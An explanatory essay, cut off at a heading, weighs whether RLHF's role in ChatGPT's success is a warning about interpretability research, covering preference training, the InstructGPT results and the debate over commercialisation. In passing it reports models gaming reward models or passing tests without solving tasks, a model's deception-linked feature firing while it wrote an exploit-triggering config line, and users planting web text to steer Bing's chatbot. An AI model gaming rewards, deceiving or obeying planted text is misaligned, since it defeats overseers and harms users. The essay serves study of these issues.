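# RLHF's commercial success as a precedent for judging interpretability research

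## RLHF, interpretability and the argument that links them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version from 2017 on, many of them because they worried that powerful AI systems would pursue unintended goals. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models a mass-market product.

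Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained network and how that produces its behaviour. As with RLHF, many of its researchers come from the part of the field that worries about AI risk, and their tools may turn out to be worth money. Some people therefore fear that interpretability will have the effects critics attribute to RLHF. Those critics say RLHF was safety work that mostly helped AI to sell, and that the sales fed a race to build more powerful systems. RLHF's defenders dispute nearly every step of that account.

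### How RLHF works

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. After only this training, it may well respond to a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on webpages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

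The first step in the recipe is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. Much of the later dispute is about whether OpenAI could have stopped after this step and had nearly as good a product.

The second step builds the reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons.) The reward model's training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

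P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same formula, which goes back to a 1952 statistical model, and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference in reward between two answers gives the odds that a person picks one over the other, just as the difference in Elo points between two players gives the odds that one beats the other.

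Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of the tides. Answer A explains them in two sentences and scores 1.5, while answer B is correct but runs to a page and scores 0.4. The gap is 1.1, and exp(1.1) is almost exactly 3, so the odds are three to one and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 75%. Training compares this prediction with the contractor's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the contractor picked A, the penalty is about 0.29. If the contractor picked B, it is about 1.39, and the training step narrows the gap between the two scores. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 101.5 and 100.4 would also yield 75%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the whole scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

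A prediction of 75% can be reasonable because people disagree about answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also acknowledged that the scores reflected the preferences of these contractors, who were following instructions from OpenAI's researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

In the third step the model practises. It writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts x and the answers y that the model gives, is

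r(x, y) − β · ln[ π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ]

Here π_start(y | x) is the probability that the model from step one gives answer y to prompt x, and π_new(y | x) is the same probability for the model in training. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model favours answers the step-one model would rarely have given, with β setting its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to limited data, and a system optimised hard enough for its score will find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term, weighted by γ, that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary internet text. Without it, the model got worse at several standard language tests.

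The tides example shows that the same human judgments can change a model slightly or drastically, depending on β. If γ is zero, the best new model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of A, the short answer, against B, the long one, therefore grow by a factor of exp(1.1/β). To take some illustrative values, that factor is three when β is 1, nine when β is 0.5, and about 60,000 when β is 0.1, at which point the model practically never gives the long answer.

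The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

### Who built it, and why

Paul Christiano first posted about the idea in 2015, according to his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He was then a young researcher in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He thought the simplest plausible approach was to have humans judge a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system on those judgments. He also expected this simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could react. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 never got as far as these problems, because they assumed that human judgments were too expensive to train on. He wanted to show that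 the expense was manageable so that people would start working on the harder problems.

For the 2017 paper, Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic), persuaded him to use real people. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip they preferred. The agents learned most of the standard tasks this way, with feedback on less than 1% of what they did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for that by hand.

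Christiano and colleagues gave two motives in their introduction. The first was concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. They wrote that being able to communicate our actual objectives would be a significant step towards addressing it. The second was usefulness. Many tasks have no clear score, and they wrote that removing that limit would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). They cited years of earlier work on learning from human preferences and presented their own contribution as scaling it up to modern networks and harder tasks.

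OpenAI next tried RLHF on language models. An early attempt in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who was also behind OpenAI's first GPT model, looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and thought language models were the most important place to study alignment. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team polished the method until, in Christiano's account, it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into production, and the people working on that became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper, took over his team. Lowe and Leike were the team leads on InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team.

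Irving, Christiano and Leike each had a further plan for when AI systems do work that people can't check unaided. Irving's was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. The hope is that people can spot a flaw in an argument more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. Christiano's was iterated amplification, which starts with a person and several AI assistants, who together can answer harder questions than the person could alone. Developers train a new AI on what the group produces, give the person copies of it as assistants, and repeat. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lays out Leike's plan, recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people give feedback to the next, more capable system. According to Christiano, these plans share their technical core with RLHF, above all the step of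 learning a reward from an overseer whose time is scarce. Ouyang and colleagues likewise called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems.

The last step, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT, is less clear. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, traces it through WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman of OpenAI was working on WebGPT by 2021. Ngo remembers him justifying it on safety grounds, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join the project. In the comments, a member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls arguing with all of them at the time that it was a poor reason. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code without the unreliable browsing, and borrowed ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. OpenAI released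 it in November 2022.

Christiano's account of RLHF as safety research may be biased, since he is describing his own work and wrote his retrospective after critics had begun to attack him. But the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper state the same purpose, and both came out before ChatGPT, so neither was written to defend it. Ngo, one of RLHF's harshest critics, does not deny that Christiano, Irving and Leike justified the work as a step towards overseeing stronger systems. He objects that the engineering became disconnected from the theory. Christiano's case for amplification had relied on the safety of imitating humans, yet the language-model papers all added RLHF because it performed better, and Ngo sees very little in them that a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have done differently. His objection counts more against the results of the work than against its motives.

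The evidence is weakest on Schulman's motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this dispute has taken place, considers Schulman safety-motivated and guesses that he would not have pursued RLHF if someone had argued hard enough that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubts this and thinks Schulman simply wants to make useful things. On this evidence, safety was the main but never the only motive of the people who led the work up to InstructGPT. For ChatGPT, the evidence is second-hand and conflicting.

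### What interpretability is

RLHF works only on outputs. A person compares two answers and picks one without seeing how the network produced them. Ouyang and colleagues faced this limit when they tried to measure honesty. An honest model is one whose statements match what it believes, but they had no way to read beliefs out of what they called a big black box, so they measured only whether the statements were true.

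Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the input and on the network's fixed weights. The weights and activations together are the model's internals. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the individual numbers stand for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

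A probe is the simplest tool for doing so. A researcher runs some thousands of statements through a model, half of them true and half false, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, usually of the form

P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the classifier does well on statements it has never seen, the activations carry information about truth. The safety purpose is easy to see: a probe might catch a model asserting something that its own internals mark as false, or planning something that its output conceals. The catch is that a classifier will latch on to anything that happened to go along with falsehood in the training examples, such as odd phrasing. Developers can also feed a probe's reading back into training as a reward signal, which puts it in much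 the position of a reward model.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the activations over many examples of some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracts the average over examples of the opposite behaviour to get a direction v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv. A suitable positive α makes the model refuse more, and a negative α makes it refuse less, though pushing α too far turns the output into gibberish. This gives safety researchers a way to reduce a dangerous tendency without retraining the model. Steering also provides a check on probes, which can find information that the model never uses. If pushing along a direction changes the behaviour, that direction has some causal effect on it.

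Both tools require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around that. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the units one by one is hopeless. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Its training penalizes two things, the error in the rebuilt activations and the amount of dictionary it uses:

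loss = (size of h − ĥ)² + λ · (sum of the strengths f of the directions in use)

with ĥ the rebuilt version and λ setting how strongly to favour short descriptions. The hope is that each direction, or feature, then stands for one recognizable thing, and that an auditor can go through the features and find a problem that no one had thought to test for. The rebuilding is never perfect, and the name on a feature is somebody's guess from the examples that activate it.

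A commenter under Ngo's post gave an example of how this can be useful, from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A feature associated with concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model was writing the line of configuration that set off an exploit. Another commenter was unimpressed and offered to bet $90 against $10 that in thirty years people will agree that no technique of this era came close to tracking deception reliably.

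### The argument in five premises

The argument for treating RLHF as a warning about interpretability is scattered across posts and comment threads, and the numbered version here is a reconstruction.

1. Researchers developed RLHF largely for the sake of safety.
2. RLHF removed a commercialization bottleneck, meaning that it supplied a missing technique without which companies could not have sold an existing capability widely.
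3. The commercial success brought money and competitors into AI sooner than they would otherwise have come.
4. The harm from that exceeded the benefit of RLHF to safety.
5. Interpretability resembles RLHF in the respects that mattered.

Habryka supplies the second and third premises. In a comment on Christiano's retrospective, he says he had been telling people for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", and he argues that ChatGPT then set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano disputes at least the size of both effects. He thinks supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that others would have started using RLHF once it mattered commercially.

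The fourth premise has fewer outright supporters than one might expect. Christiano reports it as a view held in the safety community and rejects it. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, but says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust anyone, including himself, to make that calculation. He criticizes the reasoning safety researchers used to talk themselves into the work.

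Ngo comes near the fifth only in a footnote. He is somewhat worried that Christiano's current research, on mechanistic explanations of what networks do, could end up like RLHF, though he hasn't looked into it enough to be confident. Elsewhere in the post he praises the early interpretability work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as valuable science. So one can accept much of the case against RLHF and still like interpretability.

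People draw at least three different conclusions from this material, and they do not all need the same premises.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Safety work can accelerate AI | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Dual-use safety work carries a burden of proof | 1, 2 and 3, with an effect large enough to matter; 4 as a live possibility; for interpretability, enough of 5 to show that it too has commercial uses |
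| Interpretability will probably do net harm | All five, with 4 and 5 at full strength |

One good example is enough to support the first conclusion, and many people who work on alignment at AI companies already accept it. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to oversee AI systems that are hard to check, replied to Ngo that it is basically inevitable that progress on alignment speeds up commercialization, because many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults. He considers this far from decisive. He wants the benefits weighed against the downsides, and he thinks Ngo assumed the benefits were close to zero.

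If dual-use safety work, meaning work that can also make AI more capable or more profitable, carries a burden of proof, then the people doing it must argue for it rather than rely on the safety label. History alone cannot establish that burden, which also requires a norm about who has to justify what. Christiano accepts a version of this norm. He writes that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work or automatically of net benefit, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Ngo wants a much stricter norm. In his replies to comments, he proposes that the community treat any appeal to hard-to-check counterfactuals ("someone else would have built it anyway") as rationalization by default, unless the person making it has a record of unusual integrity. One commenter objected that such a norm would rule out too many good strategies, and that people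 have no real alternative to reasoning about what would happen otherwise.

The third conclusion depends on five premises. If the first has a 95% chance of being true and each of the others has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is about 23%. These numbers are made up, and fairly generous. Interpretability could also do harm by a route that has nothing to do with RLHF, so 23% isn't the overall chance that it does net harm. For example, another commenter on Ngo's post argues that companies will sooner or later fix the safety problems that stand in the way of their products, so solving those problems early gives no extra time to benefit from the solution. By default, he expects commercially useful safety work to be worse than useless. If he is right, the five premises are irrelevant, and the harm depends on how much of interpretability is commercially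 useful.

The fifth premise of the argument from the precedent assumes more than it seems to. Net harm depends on both how much a technique speeds AI up and how much it does for safety, so interpretability would have to resemble RLHF in both respects. Interpretability could sell just as well as RLHF and still do more good than harm if it lets people catch a deceptive system that human feedback would have missed. It could also do net harm while adding very little revenue, if the tools never work well enough to catch anything.

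## Whether RLHF is what made chatbots sell

The second premise, that RLHF removed a commercialization bottleneck, is stronger than the claim that RLHF made chatbots better. A technique can greatly improve a product that would have sold without it. The relevant comparison is therefore between ChatGPT and the best chatbot OpenAI could have released in November 2022 without RLHF. Comparing ChatGPT with the GPT-3 of 2020 provides much weaker evidence, though a lot of the argument relies on it.

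ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in three ways. OpenAI had built it on GPT-3.5, a more capable model. Anyone could use it for free by typing into a webpage, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a service for developers, who for a long time had to join a waitlist. And OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. Nobody outside the company could change one of these without the others, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons.

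### What the InstructGPT experiment compared

Ouyang and colleagues ran the cleanest of these comparisons. They recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and kept those who did well on a screening test. The test covered spotting harmful outputs and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. In the main test, they compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

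Because contractors might favour a model that OpenAI had trained to please them, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Most of the prompts came from people trying out early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

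The paper's best-known result is that contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *What just happened?*, Ngo uses this result against Christiano's view that supervised fine-tuning would have done almost as well. He quotes OpenAI's announcement and adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had gone through supervised fine-tuning, citing the first chart in the paper. If that were right, it would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, because a small RLHF model would have beaten a supervised model more than 100 times its size.

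Ngo has misread the chart. It rates every model by how often contractors preferred its output to that of a supervised 175B model, but the GPT-3 in the headline result is the plain model. Ouyang and colleagues write that this model differs from InstructGPT only in lacking the fine-tuning on human data, and they report that the result held even when they gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples. The chart does include a point comparing the 1.3B model with the supervised 175B model, but the headline result compares the whole recipe, including the supervised step, with no fine-tuning at all. We therefore can't use it to determine which step produced the improvement.

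Ngo quotes a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that has the same weakness. Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work for Sparrow, DeepMind's own chatbot, and changed his mind when it did. He concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His view carries some weight because he is a rival with no stake in OpenAI's reputation. But he was contrasting RLHF with "raw networks", and nobody in this dispute thinks a raw network would have sold.

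For the largest models, the paper gives separate figures for each baseline.

| What the 175B InstructGPT competed against | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% (± 4) |
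| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on T0, another such collection | 79% (± 4) |

The third row bears most directly on the premise. Contractors preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model by nearly three to one. That is a substantial improvement, but they still preferred the supervised model's answer more than a quarter of the time.

For the second row, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good GPT-3 prompt, and they kept the one that the reward model scored highest. That prompt lowered InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71%. Much of what plain GPT-3 lacked was evidently a cue about what the user wanted, rather than the ability to do it.

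The last two rows show how much supervised fine-tuning depends on its data. The FLAN and T0 models each trained on about a million examples, mostly from tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification. They still did slightly worse than the model trained on contractors' answers to some 13,000 prompts. So it matters that Christiano specifies *good* dialogues when he talks about supervised learning.

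The 73% is an imperfect measure of what the reinforcement learning step added. InstructGPT learned from the same written answers as the supervised model, but also from the contractors' rankings. OpenAI could have paid the contractors to write more answers instead, and the experiment does not show how far that would have closed the gap. However, human comparisons also helped the supervised model somewhat, since the researchers used the reward model's scores to decide which version of it to keep. Only about 8% of the prompts were conversation, against 46% for open-ended writing, so the test provides fairly little evidence about chatbots in particular.

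The compute figures strongly favour RLHF. They are in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF training of the 175B model | 60 | 1.6% |

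The figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experiments that came before the final runs, though Ouyang and colleagues say the total was a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. That a cheap step made an expensive model much more useful is consistent with RLHF having removed a bottleneck. But supervised fine-tuning used a twelfth of the compute and delivered part of the same gain.

### The exchange of 2023

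Christiano published his retrospective within a few months of ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and other, hackier techniques could fix the obvious problems. Habryka replied that he was very confused to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

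Habryka's claim is wrong as a description of ChatGPT. He allowed for some updates to GPT-3 and guessed that none was major, but Christiano pointed to significant gains in capability between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Geoffrey Irving's recollection, which *What just happened?* takes from a book on DeepMind, also suggests that capability mattered. His group at OpenAI struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions, then decided to make the models stronger. Christiano also thought it mattered more that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT as an assistant for ordinary users and made it easy to try. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and now they could see for themselves. He added that companies were already making hundreds of millions of dollars from applications of language models.

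Other people in the thread disagreed about the interface. One thought that most of the excitement came from a convenient, free chat window, and that a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a model trained by imitation and cleverly prompted. Another had run a few informal Turing tests on text-davinci-002, OpenAI's best supervised model of the time, and found it unimpressive. He tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt it was much better at dialogue. A third had been playing with GPT-3 the month before, thought the two interfaces about equally convenient, and was struck by how much longer ChatGPT stayed coherent. These are only anecdotes, but they make it hard to believe that the interface explains everything. They also don't show that RLHF made the difference, because the underlying model had changed too.

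The best public comparison for isolating RLHF's effect is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released a few days before ChatGPT. Both started from GPT-3.5. For 002, OpenAI had people rate the model's outputs and then trained it to imitate the ones they rated highest. For 003, it used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in the InstructGPT recipe. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons and described the improvement as real but modest. Someone who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, saying that for his purposes the big step was from the original GPT-3 to 002 and the gain from 002 to 003 was much less clear.

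This supports Christiano, with two complications. First, OpenAI had said that it trained each model on the best data available at the time, so 003 may have had better data as well as a different method. Second, 002 also used human feedback, since people rated outputs and the ratings determined what the model learned. One commenter counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning, because the model produces answers, people reward some of them, and training makes those more likely. Ngo replied that it looked more like imitation. If every answer above some threshold goes into the training set, the model learns to write a typical good answer, and training doesn't push it toward a better one.

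Whether 002 counts against the premise depends on what RLHF means. If it means reinforcement learning against a reward model, 002 is evidence that companies had a decent substitute. If it means the broader practice of hiring people to judge outputs and training on their judgments, 002 is an example of RLHF, and Christiano's point is much weaker.

Another difficulty with using supervised fine-tuning to clear safety research of responsibility is that the same alignment team at OpenAI did the supervised fine-tuning for InstructGPT. If good written answers made language models saleable, people working on safety supplied those too. The best defence is that fine-tuning on examples was an ordinary idea. Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them, though usually to suit one application.

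On typical answers, the evidence favors Christiano's view of the reinforcement learning step, which made a good product noticeably better. The evidence for a bottleneck is stronger for the full package of written answers, ratings and reinforcement learning, since plain GPT-3 did badly against it and clever prompting made up only some of the difference.

### Average quality and embarrassing outputs

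Habryka also made an argument that a comparison of typical answers doesn't address. He thought that good supervised data would have been much more painful to produce, and that the resulting chatbot would have been harder to control in detail, especially to stop from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano disagreed. He thought the earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker, and that written examples give developers finer control than ratings do. But he conceded that "supervised fine-tuning is worse."

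Another commenter guessed that both men could be right. Perhaps RLHF is only slightly better at producing good responses but much better at avoiding bad ones, and perhaps companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad responses. A preference test would barely detect this advantage. Suppose two otherwise identical models write something outrageous, one once in 1,000 replies and the other once in 10,000. In side-by-side comparisons, people would prefer the safer model about 50.05% of the time. But a single outrageous reply is enough for a newspaper story, and at ten million replies a day the first model would produce 10,000 of them and the second 1,000.

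How much a model's worst outputs matter depends on the product. A person who asks for five drafts and picks the best one can ignore the worst. But the worst outputs matter a great deal for a large company's public chatbot, especially when strangers are trying to make it misbehave.

There is some reason to expect RLHF to help with rare failures. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty for each example is

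−ln π(y | x)

where y is the answer that the contractor wrote to prompt x. The model learns to make good answers likely, but no term in the sum concerns any particular bad answer that it might give instead. RLHF scores the model's own answers, bad ones included, so the training acts on its actual mistakes. It can only act on mistakes that come up, however. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear about 25 times in a run of 256,000 practice answers, the length of a standard InstructGPT run, and the reward model would have to recognize it each time. Ouyang and colleagues suggested a remedy, which is to have people deliberately provoke the model's worst behaviour and add the results to the training data.

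The InstructGPT paper's measurements are mixed. The clearest sign that reinforcement learning did something imitation had not comes from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Automatic graders judged 25% of plain GPT-3's answers to be both true and informative, compared with 27% for the supervised model and 69% for InstructGPT (all three at 175B parameters). InstructGPT's lead over the supervised model shrank when the prompt was worded differently, to 49% against 26% in one case and 32% against 21% in another.

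The results on toxic language are less favorable. An automatic scorer rated the models' outputs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more toxic text.

| Instruction to the 175B model | Plain GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

InstructGPT's output was no less offensive than the supervised model's, and when the researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT complied much more readily. They warn that the supervised model may have scored low for offensiveness because its answers were short or broken. Even so, the results count against the idea that RLHF automatically gives a company control over embarrassing outputs.

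These measurements don't refute Habryka's claim, though, because OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. Training then made the model more helpful, including to people who wanted something nasty. RLHF strengthens whatever the raters reward, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could use the same techniques to make models refuse some requests and planned to try. Habryka's claim is plausible for ChatGPT, but these measurements can't confirm it.

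### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney, and some got it to insult and threaten them. Habryka saw this as new evidence. It looked to him as though Microsoft had used the next best thing to RLHF, and he called the resulting product economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

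Ngo states as fact in *What just happened?* that Sydney had no RLHF, but in 2023 this was a guess. Habryka was relying on Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, who had inferred that Microsoft spent a few months on ordinary supervised training with chat transcripts. Habryka made his conclusion conditional on Branwen being right. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have published a full account of how they trained the model.

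Even if Branwen guessed right, Sydney is a bad test of RLHF, because he also thought Microsoft had trained it poorly. Another commenter in the thread agreed, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and the early-2022 version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, did not, though neither had gone through RLHF in the narrow sense. If Sydney was worse than existing supervised models, poor data is a simpler explanation than the absence of reinforcement learning. Habryka granted that this was quite plausible but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

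Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways that could have mattered. It read live search results, and some users were planting text on the web to steer what it wrote. It also ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March 2023, while ChatGPT had launched on GPT-3.5. Microsoft said at the time that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot or let users provoke it, and its first remedy was to limit conversations to five turns. Such a limit needs no retraining, so the improvement that followed is not evidence that RLHF fixed the problem. Microsoft also did not withdraw the product, which counts somewhat against calling it unviable.

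Sydney shows that a strong underlying model and a chat window were not enough to produce a well-behaved chatbot, even at a company with strong reasons to avoid a scandal. This supports the view that good fine-tuning was scarce in early 2023, but it provides very little evidence about whether the scarce part was reinforcement learning, good data or experience.

### Preference training since ChatGPT

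A later method separates two things that RLHF combines, the human comparisons and the reinforcement learning. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in 2023 under the name direct preference optimization. It takes the exp(r/β) rule for the best new model and runs it backwards, to work out the rewards from the probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = β · ln[ π_new(A) / π_start(A) ] − β · ln[ π_new(B) / π_start(B) ]

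The rescaling factor in that rule is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for human preferences gives the predicted chance that a person prefers A, using only the language model's own probabilities. Developers can then adjust the model until its predictions fit people's actual choices, without a separate reward model or a practice stage. In the example of the tides, suppose β is 0.5 and training has multiplied the odds of the short answer over the long one by nine. The implied gap in reward is 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1, and the predicted preference for the short answer is 75%, the same as with a reward model.

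Many developers of openly released models took up the method because it is simpler to run, and it has done better than full RLHF in some comparisons and worse in others. It came too late to be an alternative for ChatGPT, but its success suggests that reinforcement learning was the easier half of RLHF to replace, and that much of the benefit came from the comparisons between answers.

Human comparisons have also become somewhat less central since then. In its work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic began to replace human judgments of harmfulness with those of an AI system. *What just happened?* describes this as the first of several steps by which the company handed the checking of AI behaviour to AI. Companies have also put much more effort into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. The score no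 longer depends on anyone's taste, so there is no learned reward model for the system to exploit, though it may still find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

Preference training is still used for qualities that cannot be checked automatically, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined both methods in R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. It used automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and in a final round added reward models trained on preferences to make the answers more helpful and less harmful.

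Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks it is easy to forget how much raw capability drives sales. In his reply to *What just happened?*, he says intelligence is still by far the main thing AI developers compete on, and alignment is secondary, because very smart models are valuable even when they are not very aligned. Ngo expects alignment to matter more again. He thinks the next big bottleneck on capability may be grading work that nobody can yet check automatically, and that scalable oversight, the line of safety research RLHF was meant to begin, would remove it.

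## How far RLHF's success sped up the AI race

The third premise is that RLHF's commercial success brought money and competitors into AI sooner than they would have come otherwise. This depends on how much ChatGPT raised investment in AI, how much of the increase was due to RLHF, and how long the same increase would have taken without the people who developed the method. Even if ChatGPT brought in hundreds of billions of dollars, RLHF might have sped AI up by only a few days, if a chatbot without RLHF would have done nearly as well or a rival was about to launch the same thing.

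### ChatGPT's reception

ChatGPT's growth surprised nearly everyone, including OpenAI. Reuters (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that 100 million people used it in January 2023, two months after its launch. The estimate is rough because UBS worked from web-traffic data. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week.

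OpenAI's revenue also exceeded its projections. In December 2022, the company told investors to expect $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to another Reuters report, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts annualized revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. By August 2026 the figure had passed $40 billion, as The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. These later figures also reflect much better models, so they don't measure the effect of the first ChatGPT alone.

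Google's reaction is the clearest evidence that ChatGPT changed a competitor's behavior. Google was holding back its own chatbot, LaMDA. In mid-December 2022, its executives told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot could damage the company's reputation (CNBC, *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology*, 2022). About a week later, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that management had declared an emergency and the chief executive was moving teams onto AI products (*A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*, 2022). On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

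Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, but much of its part in the race began before ChatGPT. Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, wrote in *Building the New Bing* (2023) that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that October that the two companies were discussing further investment (*Microsoft in Advanced Talks to Increase Investment in OpenAI*). So the investment Microsoft announced in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion, can't simply count as an effect of ChatGPT.

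### The estimates of 2023

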